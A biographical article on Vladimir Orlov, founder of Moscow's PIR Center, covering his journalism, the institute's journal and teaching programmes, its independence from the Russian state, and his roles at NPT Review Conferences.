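# Vladimir Orlov: founder of Moscow's PIR Center, his work on nuclear nonproliferation and his institute's turn to new technologies

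## From Moscow News reporter to nuclear policy, 1968 to 1994

Vladimir A. Orlov, born in Moscow on 4 October 1968, is a Russian specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and the means of making them. He founded the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on international security, in 1994 and directs it today. As of 2026, he is also a professor at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), the Russian Foreign Ministry's university, and academic director of a master's programme there. He presides over the Trialogue Club International, a discussion club for diplomats, business people and security experts, and edits the Security Index Yearbook.

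Most of the detail about Orlov's life comes from the PIR Center's own pages, chiefly *Dr. Vladimir A. Orlov*, and from *Can a New Generation of Experts Restore Nuclear Security?* (2019), a profile by Carnegie Corporation of New York, one of the centre's funders. The little outside evidence for his early years includes a 1990 American newspaper report and a CV from about 2000 on the Nautilus Institute's website. Orlov presumably supplied the CV himself, but it gives months where the other accounts give only years.

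### The treaty and the Soviet arsenal

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968, three months before Orlov's birth, and came into force in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear powers, the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons, and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna check that its civil nuclear material is not used in weapons. In return, the five powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all members keep the right to civil nuclear energy. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

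Members normally meet every five years at a Review Conference to assess how well everyone is keeping these promises, and they hold preparatory meetings in several of the years in between. At each conference they try to agree on a final document by consensus, so a single government can block it. The treaty's drafters had given it an initial term of 25 years, so in 1995 the members also had to decide whether to extend it, and they made it permanent.

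The NPT made no provision for the breakup of a nuclear power. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left tens of thousands of nuclear weapons spread over eleven time zones, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. Most were in Russia, but there were also long-range missiles and warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. If those three countries had kept the weapons, they would have fit no category in the treaty, because none had tested a bomb before 1967. In Lisbon in May 1992, they agreed to join the treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine then hesitated, wanting security guarantees and compensation first, and joined only in December 1994. The last warheads outside Russia were returned there in 1996.

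Specialists also worried about tactical weapons, which are built for the battlefield and have shorter ranges and smaller yields than the warheads on long-range missiles. Some were small enough to fit into a duffel bag. Another worry was the theft of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A bomb requires one or the other, and obtaining it is the hardest part of making one. Soviet institutes held both, and had relied on guards, closed cities and fear of the police more than on precise inventories. Those protections weakened as wages went unpaid and borders opened. The United States began paying to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet republics, under what became the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program.

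Russia did have people who understood all this. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, they worked in the technical institutes and the Foreign Ministry and had few places to discuss it in public with one another, let alone with journalists or members of parliament. That shortage of open discussion matters for Orlov's career because he came to the subject from a newspaper, with no scientific or technical education.

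### Havana and the Moscow News

Orlov studied from 1985 to 1990 at MGIMO, which trained Soviet diplomats. He specialised in international journalism and Latin America and graduated with honours. He interned in Havana, first at the Soviet embassy and then at the office of Novosti, the state press agency.

The sources disagree slightly about when the internship took place. The PIR Center's biography of him puts it after his degree, but its press item about Cuba (PIR Center, 2026) has him working there in the late 1980s. The late 1980s fits better, because his critical article about the island came out in March 1990 and, going by the dates in the Nautilus Institute CV, he joined the staff of the *Moscow News* only that August. He most likely went to Havana as a student and wrote the article, at 21, before he had a job at the paper.

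*Moscow News* was a weekly closely identified with perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's reform programme. Orlov's harsh article described an impoverished Cuba where popular discontent was beginning to show, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Paper Portrays Cuba as Police State*. He wrote that Cuban society was more stable than most socialist societies because of the committees for the defence of the revolution, neighbourhood bodies that tracked down people who listened to foreign radio or held "politically immature conversations". Rationing covered almost everything, and he called it "a barrier to poverty" that "gives no stimulus to work". He thought the Cuban leadership, in attacking reform in Moscow and Eastern Europe, was casting itself as "a wise man who alone knows the true path".

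Other reporting from that spring supports Orlov's main points. The New York Review of Books described the committees as a round-the-clock surveillance network, noted that rationing had lasted for all 31 years of the revolution, and reported that Fidel Castro despised perestroika as a betrayal of Marxism-Leninism. Cuba was then receiving about six billion dollars a year in Soviet subsidies. On 7 March, the day Orlov's article appeared, Castro told the Federation of Cuban Women in a four-hour speech to prepare for possible serious trouble in the Soviet Union.

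The American report called the article a rare attack on an ally, which seems fair for the Soviet press as a whole. It was less bold for the *Moscow News*, which Cuba had already banned in August 1989, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported, after Soviet publications began to criticise Castro and raise the possibility of cutting aid. Orlov was adding to a dispute his editors had already started, though few interns would have put their names to such an article. Carnegie Corporation of New York calls it "much-discussed", and the coverage it got in California gives that some support.

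His tone on Cuba has changed a lot since then. After spending several weeks there as a writer in 2026, he said the country "stands on its own two feet" and blamed what he called an American policy of suffocation, in remarks quoted by the PIR Center. He still thought Russia did not need to shower the island with handouts.

Orlov could have joined the Foreign Ministry, but he chose Moscow News. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, he was drawn by the changes of the time and the opportunities they seemed to offer. He covered the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 and the end of the Soviet Union that December. He then developed sources in Boris Yeltsin's new administration, entering the Kremlin through the Spassky Gate for his interviews. He recalls that he went from being a very polite student to a brash reporter, and says the brashness was useful later.

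Yuri Baturin, who was Yeltsin's aide for legal affairs and then for national security, often visited the *Moscow News* offices to see Yegor Yakovlev, and remembers a group of journalists there led by Orlov. *«Без галстука» № 77 с Юрием Батуриным* (Аствацатуров, 2025), a Russian-language interview for the PIR Center, records his surprise that journalists were pushing into a field he thought nobody could manage without science. Baturin is a friend of the centre speaking in its own interview series, so his warmth is weak evidence. His memory of a group is more useful, because most accounts of these years describe Orlov as acting nearly alone.

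Orlov rose quickly at the paper, from columnist to political analyst to department head. He joined its board of directors in March 1994, aged 25, and became vice president in November 1995. He left at the end of 1996, so for more than two years he ran his institute while holding a senior post at the newspaper.

The Trialogue Club also grew out of the *Moscow News*. According to the PIR Center, Orlov founded it in 1993, when it was called the "Moscow News" Club. The PIR Center's online museum displays the envelopes in which the club sent its first "exclusive letters" that year, sealed with the newspaper's own adhesive tape. The club later became the P.I.R. Club and then took its present name. It is older than the institute that now houses it, and it seems to have begun as the newspaper's service for readers who wanted more than the weekly edition gave them. By the PIR Center's count, Orlov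 has since chaired 125 of the club's sessions.

### Red mercury or Ukraine's warheads

Orlov's turn to nuclear matters has two beginnings, depending on who is telling it and to whom.

Orlov gave his own version in December 2009 in Monterey, California, at the twentieth anniversary of what is now the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The centre trains specialists in stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and its founding director is the American scholar William Potter. In 1992 Potter brought together a fairly small group of experts from the United States, Russia and other former Soviet republics. In *Nonproliferation Education in the Fight against Nuclear Weapons*, Orlov (2009) called it the first meeting of its kind on American soil. The participants included Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who had helped to negotiate the NPT. Orlov came as a young journalist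 who, by his own account, knew very little about the subject. He was drawn more by "so-called red mercury and some other murky things" than by the large questions of nonproliferation and disarmament.

Red mercury was a supposed bomb ingredient that swindlers offered for sale across the former Soviet bloc in the early 1990s. Nobody has ever shown that it exists. The story involved smugglers, spies and large sums of money, so it is easy to see why a 23-year-old reporter would prefer it to the wording of disarmament treaties.

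Carnegie Corporation of New York's profile of Orlov begins the story a year later and omits the 1992 meeting. In its account, Orlov was growing disenchanted with political journalism when he travelled to Ukraine in 1993 to cover talks between Yeltsin and the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, about the Soviet warheads there. He immediately found the issue fascinating and urgent. He began to read about it and made reporting trips to Belarus and Kazakhstan, where he wrote about the weapons and material going back to Russia. The two presidents had to settle the fate of the warheads for long-range missiles and bombers. The profile emphasizes the danger of small tactical weapons, but those had left Ukraine by the spring of 1992.

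The two accounts do not contradict each other on any fact. Orlov could have attended an expert meeting in 1992, come away thinking mostly about smugglers, and become interested in the larger subject a year later. His remark that he was not yet very interested in 1992 also helps explain why someone might leave that year out. But the suggestion in the funder's profile that he discovered the topic in Ukraine is wrong. He had already travelled overseas to hear specialists discuss it, and Potter is unlikely to have given a place to a journalist with no interest in nuclear issues.

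Each version also suits its occasion. Orlov was speaking at an anniversary party for the Monterey centre, so it was natural to begin there and play up how little he had known before he arrived. The profile needed a scene that would show general readers why the subject mattered, and two presidents bargaining over warheads did that better than a seminar would. Most likely, he was curious about nuclear smuggling as a reporter by 1992 and became seriously interested in policy from 1993. His early articles would be the best test of this, but Carnegie Corporation of New York gives only their themes: nuclear smuggling, the lack of controls in many Russian laboratories and institutes, and the first negotiations with the United States over joint security projects. Both interests appear in that list. Orlov said he was surprised that readers took as much interest in these articles as in his stories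 about Yeltsin and the oligarchs.

### Monterey, 1994

Orlov returned to Potter's centre as a visiting scholar from February to May 1994. Potter remembers him as "exceptionally young and exceptionally inquisitive". Orlov told Carnegie Corporation of New York that in those days he had to work out for himself the difference between uranium-238 and uranium-235, which is basic to the field. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235, which can, makes up less than 1 per cent. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. A country that can enrich uranium for reactors has most of what it needs to enrich it for weapons, and much of the diplomacy about inspections follows from that.

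In a 2009 speech, Orlov credited Monterey with offering more than technical knowledge. He said he knew of no better place for a journalist or young researcher "to put things in context". He admired the centre for building a community of experts on both sides of the ocean, and joked that this made it the world's major proliferator of knowledge. He was speaking as a guest at an anniversary, fifteen years after the event, but his later work gives his praise some weight. In the same speech, he said he wanted the PIR Center to become more like Potter's institute, and listed the internships, summer schools and textbook it already had.

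His interests also shifted from red mercury to the broader nonproliferation agenda. In 1997 he defended a dissertation at MGIMO on the future of the nonproliferation regime and the results of the 1995 NPT conference. That conference was the first of several Review Conferences he took part in, at some of them as an adviser to the Russian delegation. He kept working with people he had met in California. The Nautilus Institute CV lists a 1998 article with Potter and two newspaper pieces from 2000 with Timerbaev.

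The dates of Orlov's 1994 stay in Monterey are hard to fit with Carnegie Corporation of New York's account, in which he came home, wrote more and more about nuclear issues, and then, in the spring of 1994, thought of a Russian journal on the subject. There was hardly time for all that if he was in California until May. The PIR Center celebrates its anniversary on 30 April, so he seems to have founded it while he was still a visiting scholar in Monterey.

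## The PIR Center, its journal and its teaching

In the spring of 1994, Orlov's main aim was to start a Russian-language journal on nuclear policy and nuclear security, an idea he now describes as "modest and entirely unambitious". According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, he and a few early supporters set up the PIR Center alongside the journal and thought of it as an informal clubhouse. The initials come from the Russian for "policy studies in Russia" and also spell the Russian word for a feast. The founders seem to have intended the pun, since the PIR Center's online museum has a dictionary entry for the word photocopied in 1994.

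### A journal for a closed field

Orlov called the journal *Yaderny Kontrol*, or *Nuclear Control*. Potter remembers that conditions in Russia by then allowed new ideas, but that nobody was publishing them for more than "a very tiny group of people". Orlov's old sources in the Kremlin passed copies to senior policymakers, and leading politicians and nuclear officials gave the journal long interviews. A Foreign Ministry official once rang Orlov, angry about an article on the spread of missile technology. The call surprised and pleased Orlov, because it meant that the ministry was reading the journal. This is Orlov's own account, and Carnegie Corporation of New York gives neither a date nor the official's name. It is believable, though, because diplomats who had always discussed missile exports in private would have disliked seeing a journalist write about them publicly.

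The journal is usually dated to 1994, but it first appeared more than six months after the PIR Center opened. *Информационный бюллетень* (2026), the center's Russian-language newsletter, gives the journal's birthday as 15 November 1994, which the staff celebrate as Rhino Day. The museum's copy of issue No. 1, however, is dated January 1995. A trial issue may have come first, or the printers may have dated the first issue ahead.

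The contents page of the winter 2000 *Yaderny Kontrol (Nuclear Control) Digest*, the English edition of the PIR Center's journal, shows the range of material it published. The editors opened with a call for a united front against a new wave of terrorism. They interviewed Vladimir Yakovlev, who commanded Russia's Strategic Missile Forces and described them as the state's shield, and Viktor Yerastov of the Ministry of Atomic Energy. Ivan Safranchuk, who still writes for the centre's publications, contributed an article headed "75% of Russians Stand for Nonproliferation". Readers presumably valued having such officials on the record at all, even when, like Yakovlev, they praised their own forces.

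American foundations helped to pay for this. The John Merck Fund's grant record, *PIR Center for Policy Studies in Russia* (1996), shows that the fund gave money that June specifically to publish the journal, which was then a monthly. The MacArthur and Ford foundations also supported the centre early on, and Carnegie Corporation of New York made its first grant in 2000. Carnegie credits *Yaderny Kontrol* as the first forum run by Russians themselves, rather than directed from Western capitals, in which Russians discussed nonproliferation. Russians do seem to have edited the journal, but Western money kept it going.

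### Security Index and the Yearbook

In 2007 Orlov turned *Yaderny Kontrol* into *Security Index*, with separate Russian and English editions and a wider range of subjects. The PIR Center launched the hundredth issue in 2012 in Moscow, Geneva and Vienna. From 2006 to 2018 Orlov also led a second organisation, the Centre russe d'études politiques in Geneva.

The PIR Center does not say when the journal ended, but the last issue in its count, number 112, probably came out in early 2015. The hundredth issue appeared at the beginning of 2012 and the third issue of 2014 was number 110, which works out to four issues a year. Orlov gave up the directorship in April 2015. The centre says he led the journal as editor-in-chief through 112 issues, so the figure may cover only the issues he edited, and others could have followed. *Security Index* resumed in 2018 as a series of occasional papers, each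 on a single topic, with Orlov again as chief editor. If issue 112 was the last, the gap lasted about three years.

*Yaderny Kontrol* is still the name of an electronic bulletin. For Rhino Day in 2025, the staff designed an issue to look like one from 1995 and reprinted the journal's coverage of the 1995 decision to make the NPT permanent.

The third form of *Security Index* is the Yearbook, an English-language book that the PIR Center produces with MGIMO. The first volume, published in 2024, has 575 pages. According to the introduction to the second volume, the PIR Center's *War, Peace and No Prophecies*, the centre sent the first to 62 countries. The second volume appeared online on 29 December 2025, and by May 2026 the centre was only beginning to distribute the printed version.

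The second volume has 29 chapters, including one on the future of the NPT, which Orlov co-wrote, and one on artificial intelligence in war. Orlov (2026) counted 32 authors in *Remarks by Dr. Vladimir Orlov at the Presentation of the Security Index*, while his centre's newsletter credits 27 experts. The higher figure probably includes interviewers and writers whose pieces were reprinted, several of whom are missing from the newsletter's gallery of contributors. The writers and interviewees include the foreign minister of Belarus and Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister.

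The journal's readership has changed more than its name. Orlov started *Yaderny Kontrol* so that Russians could argue about nuclear policy in Russian, and the English digest was a by-product. The Yearbook is for foreign experts, officials and students, and covers how Russia sees the world.

### Orlov leaves and comes back

Orlov ran the institute for its first 21 years. *Vladimir Orlov*, a World Economic Forum profile, dates his resignation to April 2015 and says he stayed on the executive board. His successor was Albert Zulkharneev, who had started at the centre as an intern and had run its education programme since 2013. The PIR Center has given both 2014 and 2015 for the change. April 2015 is the more precise date, and it fits Orlov's later remark that Zulkharneev had led the organisation for almost five years.

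In August 2019 Carnegie Corporation of New York presented the handover as a success, saying the centre was proving its mission by raising a new generation of experts and letting one of them take charge. Three months later the board unanimously made Orlov director again. The PIR Center (2019) did not explain why. Orlov thanked Zulkharneev, who stayed on as a consultant, and the board endorsed Orlov's efforts at "optimizing the organization's structure".

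Something had presumably gone wrong, or at least the board thought the centre needed its founder. Orlov promised more work on nuclear nonproliferation, the subject on which the centre had built its reputation. He also promised fewer crowded conferences, with small meetings of officials and independent experts instead. He admitted that the centre's "boutique" style left it vulnerable.

He has remained in charge since then. In December 2024 the board adopted his proposals for another restructuring and elected a director, the PIR Center (2024) reported. In April 2026 he chose Alexandra Zubenko as deputy director, according to the PIR Center (2026). She too had started there as an intern.

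### Lectures, a textbook and the Zvenigorod school

The PIR Center's teaching began at the Moscow Engineering Physics Institute, which trains many of Russia's nuclear specialists. Orlov noticed that students there learned a great deal of physics but little about export controls or nuclear security, so he gave a series of lectures that grew into a course module for master's students.

The PIR Center also published a 500-page textbook, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Carnegie Corporation of New York calls it the first academic book on the subject in Russian and reports that universities ordered copies by the hundred. Orlov was its executive editor and one of its authors, and the textbook later grew to two volumes. In a 2022 interview that the PIR Center republished, he called the centre "obvious monopolists" in good Russian-language work of this kind. He meant this as a boast, but if he is right,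 Russian students have few other places to find a second opinion.

The summer school is the best-known part of the teaching. According to Orlov's official biography, he founded it in 2000 in Zvenigorod, a town outside Moscow, but Carnegie Corporation of New York says the first session took place in Moscow in 2001. The April 2019 session was the nineteenth, which points to 2001 if the school ran every year. Orlov may have had the idea, or found the money, a year before the first students arrived. By 2026 he had been academic director of 23 sessions.

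A few dozen young professionals from Russia and other former Soviet republics attended the first school. The lectures ranged from the history of the NPT to dual-use technologies, which have both civil and military applications. The lecturers included people, some of them American, who had negotiated arms control treaties. Teaching was in Russian, which opened a field dominated by English to people whom other courses shut out. In 2022 Orlov said a class usually had 25 students and at least as many teachers. Some sessions end in a formal debate, such as one in 2019 over whether nuclear weapons make the world safer.

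Two former students told Carnegie Corporation of New York how the course had helped them. Bakyt Dzhusupov, who attended in 2008 as a junior Kyrgyz diplomat, found it strict. He said it helped him in 2017, when he became ambassador in Vienna and had to deal with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Elena Chernenko, a journalist at the Moscow newspaper *Kommersant*, attended in 2012. When Russia and the United States negotiated the removal of Syria's chemical weapons a year later, she already knew how the treaty banning such weapons worked and whom to call. She now lectures at the school and sits on the PIR Center's board. A funder naturally picks its best examples, but both accounts are specific about what the students learned and when they used it.

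The total number of graduates is less certain. Orlov's biography gives it as more than 1,000, living in 62 countries. The centre's newsletter also gives a figure of more than 1,000, but for the centre's whole community, which includes staff, interns, consultants and board members. Its list of where they come from has 36 entries. So the school and the degree programmes have probably produced somewhat fewer than 1,000 graduates between them.

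### The double degree with Monterey

In about 2013 Zulkharneev suggested a joint master's degree with the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the graduate school in Monterey to which Potter's centre belongs. Orlov worked out the details with Potter and with Anatoly Torkunov, the rector of MGIMO. The three institutions signed a memorandum in Montreux, Switzerland, in October 2014 (PIR Center, 2025), seven months after Russia annexed Crimea. The PIR Center's page on the programme, *International Dual Degree M.A. Program*, gives the date as 2015. This is probably when the formal contracts were signed, since the PIR Center's *Call for applications for Dual Degree Master's Program in Nonproliferation Studies* (2016) also begins its account in late 2015. The first class started in autumn 2016.

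Students spent one semester at MGIMO and two in Monterey. In the fourth semester they wrote a thesis and did an internship, often at a ministry, a United Nations body or a research institute. They earned a degree from each university. Adlan Margoev, a member of the first class, told Carnegie Corporation of New York that almost everyone disagreed when they discussed national positions, and that there were "far less problems" once people explained what worried them.

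Eighteen students began the program in Moscow in 2018, according to Middlebury's *Campus Notes* (2018). The last class had five students. In all, 53 people from Russia, the United States and about ten other countries graduated.

In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an interviewer asked Orlov whether anything had changed. He answered, "It's incredible, but everything remains the same." The agreement had survived, and Russian students were in California despite what he called monstrous visa problems. But the PIR Center lists its sixth class as running from 2021 to 2023 and its seventh from 2023 to 2025, so no class began in the autumn of 2022, although a new one had started every year until then.

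Orlov went to Monterey in the spring of 2023 to discuss how to adapt the programme. The PIR Center (2023) reported that both sides were ready to continue. Five students began in Moscow that year and defended their theses in June 2025, but no new cohort followed. Zubenko, one of the five and now the deputy director, hoped that the programme would start again, according to the PIR Center's *The seventh cohort of students graduated* (2025). Jeffrey Knopf, who chaired the nonproliferation degree in Monterey, wrote more cautiously of the programme's "apparent end". The PIR Center insisted that it was not saying goodbye, but its website now lists the programme among archived projects.

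Neither side has given a reason. Middlebury's decision to close its Monterey degree programmes is a possible one, but its trustees voted on that in August 2025, two months after the last class had finished. WAMC's *Middlebury College announces elimination of graduate programs at its Monterey California campus* (2025) reports that the college's president blamed falling enrolment and unsustainable deficits for the closure. The war had already made the Moscow semester doubtful. In its cost estimates for 2023–24, the Middlebury Institute priced living in Russia for periods "when that option is available". MGIMO and the PIR Center had also started their own master's programme in September 2024, while the last double-degree students were still enrolled.

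The partnership probably ran out of students and practical options before anyone formally ended it, and the closure then removed the partner needed to revive it. Middlebury is keeping Potter's research centre open, so some contact could continue without the degree.

The replacement programme, International Security, admits 25 students a year. It is meant to train staff for foreign-policy organisations, according to the PIR Center's *On September 4, an organizational meeting for the students* (2024). The PIR Center (2026) reported that the second intake included students from Kazakhstan, China, Slovakia, Tajikistan, Chad and Japan, and that the first class graduated on 25 June 2026. Orlov calls the programme a success. It is already larger than the double degree was in its last years, but unlike double-degree students, its students do not spend a year studying in the other country.

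### How independent is the institute?

Orlov has always called the PIR Center independent. In 2019 he told Carnegie Corporation of New York that he wanted it to stay a place for free debate "without external pressure", though he conceded that the wide-eyed romanticism of the early years had given way to realpolitik. Zulkharneev thought the center's best protection was to be useful, since there was no point in pressuring people whose work was in demand.

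The question became more pressing in 2022, when the centre opened an office at MGIMO and formed a consortium with it under Priority 2030, a state programme that funds the development of Russian universities. Orlov told MGIMO's magazine that the centre had been independent for 28 years and would remain so, and that it was joining as an expert institute, not as a university department. He said MGIMO had been a partner from the start and Torkunov had signed the founding documents. He added that the consortium would help the centre digitise its textbook and the archive left to it by Roland Timerbaev, the Soviet NPT negotiator.

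This has some merit. The PIR Center has its own board and chooses its own projects, and it has always depended on outside funding. A Russian university programme need not make it a government department, any more than American grants made it an American institute in the 1990s. American support was also becoming harder to get. The MacArthur Foundation closed its Moscow office in 2015, after Russian legislators put it on a list of foreign organisations they wanted to ban.

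Some outsiders have continued to treat the centre as a serious partner since the invasion. The National Security Archive (2023), a research institute at George Washington University, called it "the main Russian nonproliferation NGO" and published interviews that the centre's experts had conducted with veteran Russian negotiators.

But the centre was close to the state well before 2022. When the board brought Orlov back in 2019, it called the centre a "valuable tool of Russian public diplomacy", an odd description of an independent institute. He was already heading a research centre at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy and kept that job. He reports to a ten-member board, on which he also sits. A retired lieutenant general chairs it, and other members work for the Diplomatic Academy, the academy of the missile forces and the state nuclear company Rosatom. Chernenko, the *Kommersant*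 journalist, is one of the few members from outside the state and its universities and institutes.

The stated aims have also changed. An undated description of the centre from EDGE Funders Alliance, a network of grant-makers, lists promoting democracy and the rule of law in Russia as the first objective. Others are to inform the Russian public and to analyse security issues independently "from a Russian perspective". In May 2026, at a forum organised by Russia's Security Council, Orlov said that the Yearbook's task was "to communicate Russia's position" to foreign academics and business people, answer accusations against Russia and promote a balanced, expert view. A Russian perspective was part of the plan from early on, but an analyst with that perspective can still conclude that the Russian government is wrong, which is much harder for someone whose job is to communicate its position.

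Orlov told the forum that he wanted foreign contributors who were professional, constructive and ready for serious dialogue. The centre's newsletter praises the Yearbook for including people from countries Russia classes as unfriendly who do not share their governments' "anti-Russian" approach. Potter appears in the second volume, in a conversation reprinted from 2009.

Bruno Rukavina, a reader in Zagreb, wrote to the editors that the Yearbook works as "both scholarship and positioning". He found its analyses clearly shaped by Russia's strategic worldview, and valuable for that reason, because they show how Russian experts think. To his credit, Orlov printed the letter in his introduction to the second volume. Rukavina's description seems about right, and it fits the whole institute today. The PIR Center is organisationally independent, but its flagship publication is now meant to present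 the Russian state's case abroad.

Orlov can still criticise officials sharply over money. In November 2025 he accepted the centre's award for best Russian non-profit in international relations from the People's Front, a political movement that Vladimir Putin founded. At the same event he accused government agencies and companies of freeloading. He said they saw no need to support non-profits that would do the work anyway and bring them the finished product.

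## NPT Review Conferences, advisory posts and views on nuclear weapons

Orlov has also worked directly with the Russian government, advising its delegations at NPT Review Conferences. His official biography, which the PIR Center updated in March 2026, lists him as a participant in the conferences of 1995, 2000, 2010, 2015 and 2022, "including as a counsellor to the Russian delegation". It does not specify when he was a counsellor, and it omits one conference he attended.

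### His role at the conferences

The missing conference is the one in 2005. Orlov (2015), in *2015 NPT Review Conference in the Eyes of a Russian Participant*, says he attended it, and the United Nations list of participants includes him. He is listed under non-governmental organisations, as one of three people from the PIR Center, and not among the 35 names in the Russian delegation. Another of the three was Roland Timerbaev, the former Soviet negotiator.

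The Luxembourg Forum's profile *Orlov Vladimir* lists him as an adviser to the Russian delegation at the 2010 and 2015 NPT Review Conferences. The forum, an international group of nuclear specialists, probably relied on a CV from Orlov, so the profile is not fully independent evidence. It lists no official role for him at the 1995 and 2000 conferences, and he most likely attended those as an observer.

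Just before or during the 2010 conference, he and three colleagues edited a short briefing book for diplomats, the PIR Center's *NPT-2010*. It had a 600-word guide to the treaty and sections on withdrawal from it, the nuclear test ban and the Middle East. Yevgeny Buzhinsky and Oleg Rozhkov, who had both been in Russia's delegation to the 2005 conference, reviewed the text.

Orlov's participation in the NPT Review Conferences is best documented for 2022. The provisional United Nations list for that August includes him among Russia's alternate representatives, who can stand in for the main ones, and gives his title only as "Director, PIR-Center". Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, led the delegation of 28. Apart from Orlov and one adviser at Rosatom, everyone in it came from the Foreign Ministry or a Russian embassy or mission.

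The word "counsellor" in the biography probably means only that Orlov advised the delegation, since the Russian word *sovetnik* means both "counsellor" and "adviser". In a foreign ministry, a counsellor is a fairly senior career diplomat, one rank above a first secretary, and nothing suggests that Orlov ever held that rank. Advisers at these conferences typically help with statements and working papers, follow the committees and sound out other delegations. The head of the delegation decides what to accept, on instructions from the capital.

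Orlov does not seem to have gone to the 2026 conference. The PIR Center profile of him still lists conferences only up to 2022. He opened a seminar on the results in Moscow that June, according to the PIR Center's *Outcomes of the 11th NPT Review Conference* (2026), but the main account of events came from Andrei Belousov, who had led the Russian delegation. (This Belousov is an ambassador-at-large, not the politician of the same name who became defence minister in 2024.)

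| Conference | Orlov's role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Attended | Treaty made permanent, but no final document |
| 2000 | Attended | Final document with 13 steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | Attended for the PIR Center | No final document |
| 2010 | Adviser to the Russian delegation | Final document with a 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | Adviser to the Russian delegation | No final document |
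| 2022 | Alternate representative of Russia | No final document |
| 2026 | Apparently absent | No final document |

Orlov is therefore a diplomat only in a loose sense. He has spent his working life outside the diplomatic service, but the ministry trusts him enough as an expert to have included him in a Russian delegation as an accredited member.

### The last night in 2015

Orlov's fullest firsthand account of one of these conferences is his report on the 2015 meeting, written for members of his Trialogue Club. He had gone to New York hoping for a repeat of 2000, when governments reached agreement despite bad relations between the great powers. Many of his colleagues told him he was too optimistic.

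He read the conference president's 24-page draft at midnight on 21 May, with one day left. At first he thought it was a victory for the countries pressing for disarmament and a capitulation by the five nuclear powers. On a closer reading, he decided it was a reasonable compromise. The draft urged Russia and the United States to begin talks on deeper cuts "as soon as possible", and the eight states holding up the nuclear test ban treaty to ratify it without waiting for one another.

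The section on the Middle East decided the outcome. In 1995, NPT members had called for a zone in the region free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and in 2010 they had set a 2012 deadline for a conference to discuss it, but that conference never met. Under the 2015 draft, which Orlov says came mostly from Russian proposals, the UN Secretary-General would have convened the conference and invited every state in the region, including Israel, which has never joined the NPT. The conference would have gone ahead even if Israel stayed away, and none of its sponsors could have vetoed it.

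The United States refused, with support from Britain and Canada. Iran asked for a break so that delegations could try once more, but this produced no agreement. Orlov blamed the United States and thought that Israeli officials had phoned Washington during the final hours. He could not have known that, and he was describing the defeat of his own delegation's proposal. But Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, support his main point, reporting that the United States blocked consensus in 2015 over the Middle East conference. They write for the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for disarmament and has no reason to favour Moscow.

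### Advisory posts

Orlov's first advisory post had the clearest result. In 2001 the UN Secretary-General appointed him a consultant to a study on disarmament and nonproliferation education. The study group consisted of ten government experts, and Orlov gives William Potter of Monterey much of the credit for bringing it together. Their work led to a report by the Secretary-General in 2002, and the General Assembly then based a resolution on it.

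The experts wanted this kind of education to reach nearly everyone, from schoolchildren to customs officers and trade unionists. They also called for teaching material in languages other than English and for a UN website, with chat rooms, in all six official UN languages. Orlov was a consultant rather than one of the ten experts, so it is hard to know how much of this was his idea, but the recommendation on languages matches what he was already doing in Russian. He told the Monterey anniversary audience that by 2009 governments and others had not carried out even half of the recommendations. By then he had set up an online course for Russian speakers, partly with money from the US Department of Energy.

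From 2014 to 2020 Orlov headed a centre on global trends and international organisations at the Diplomatic Academy, where the Foreign Ministry trains its staff. In 2014 he also joined an advisory board to the Russian government, where he served until 2019, and an anti-corruption advisory board under the president's office, where he served until 2018. The Luxembourg Forum also lists him as a member of the Defence Ministry's public board. From 2015 to 2018 he served on the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters.

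These jobs may help explain why he gave up running the PIR Center in April 2015, the month that year's Review Conference opened. He had also moved closer to the government. When he advised the Russian delegation that spring, he worked for an academy belonging to the ministry in charge of the delegation.

Results from these later posts are much harder to find. Orlov's biography lists a report and a resolution from the UN education study, but nothing comparable from the UN disarmament board, the academy or the Russian boards. The disarmament board gives the Secretary-General advice that he is free to ignore. Orlov attended its session in New York in the summer of 2015, when members met Ban Ki-moon, and came away more convinced that the nonproliferation regime was in trouble. The Foreign Ministry did give him a medal in 2018 for his contribution to international cooperation.

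He has also taught at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. He has been a member of the Russian International Affairs Council, the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy, the International Nuclear Energy Academy, a World Economic Forum council on nuclear security, and the editorial board of the *Washington Quarterly*.

### From abolition to a lower threshold

In his 2009 speech in Monterey, Orlov said that nonproliferation education was only a tool. He called better export controls and security vital, but said "the objective should be a world free of nuclear weapons". This was easy to say in 2009, because Barack Obama had made the same goal American policy that April. It is also standard language for Russian officials. Belousov (2026), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, told the latest Review Conference that a world free of nuclear weapons remained a foremost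 international priority. So we can't infer much from Orlov's statement about how soon he thought disarmament should happen, or what Russia should give up first.

He was more specific after Russia invaded Ukraine. In the 2022 interview with MGIMO's magazine, which the PIR Center republished, he said that using nuclear weapons in Ukraine was unnecessary and that nobody was considering it. He thought limited nuclear use was impossible because it would end in total war. He put the probability of nuclear use at "minimal", but refused to call it zero. He dismissed the idea of an officer pressing a button by mistake. He worried instead that Russia or the United States might misread information about the other during what he called an information war. He saw greater risks of nuclear use or proliferation in South Asia, North-East Asia and the Middle East than in Europe.

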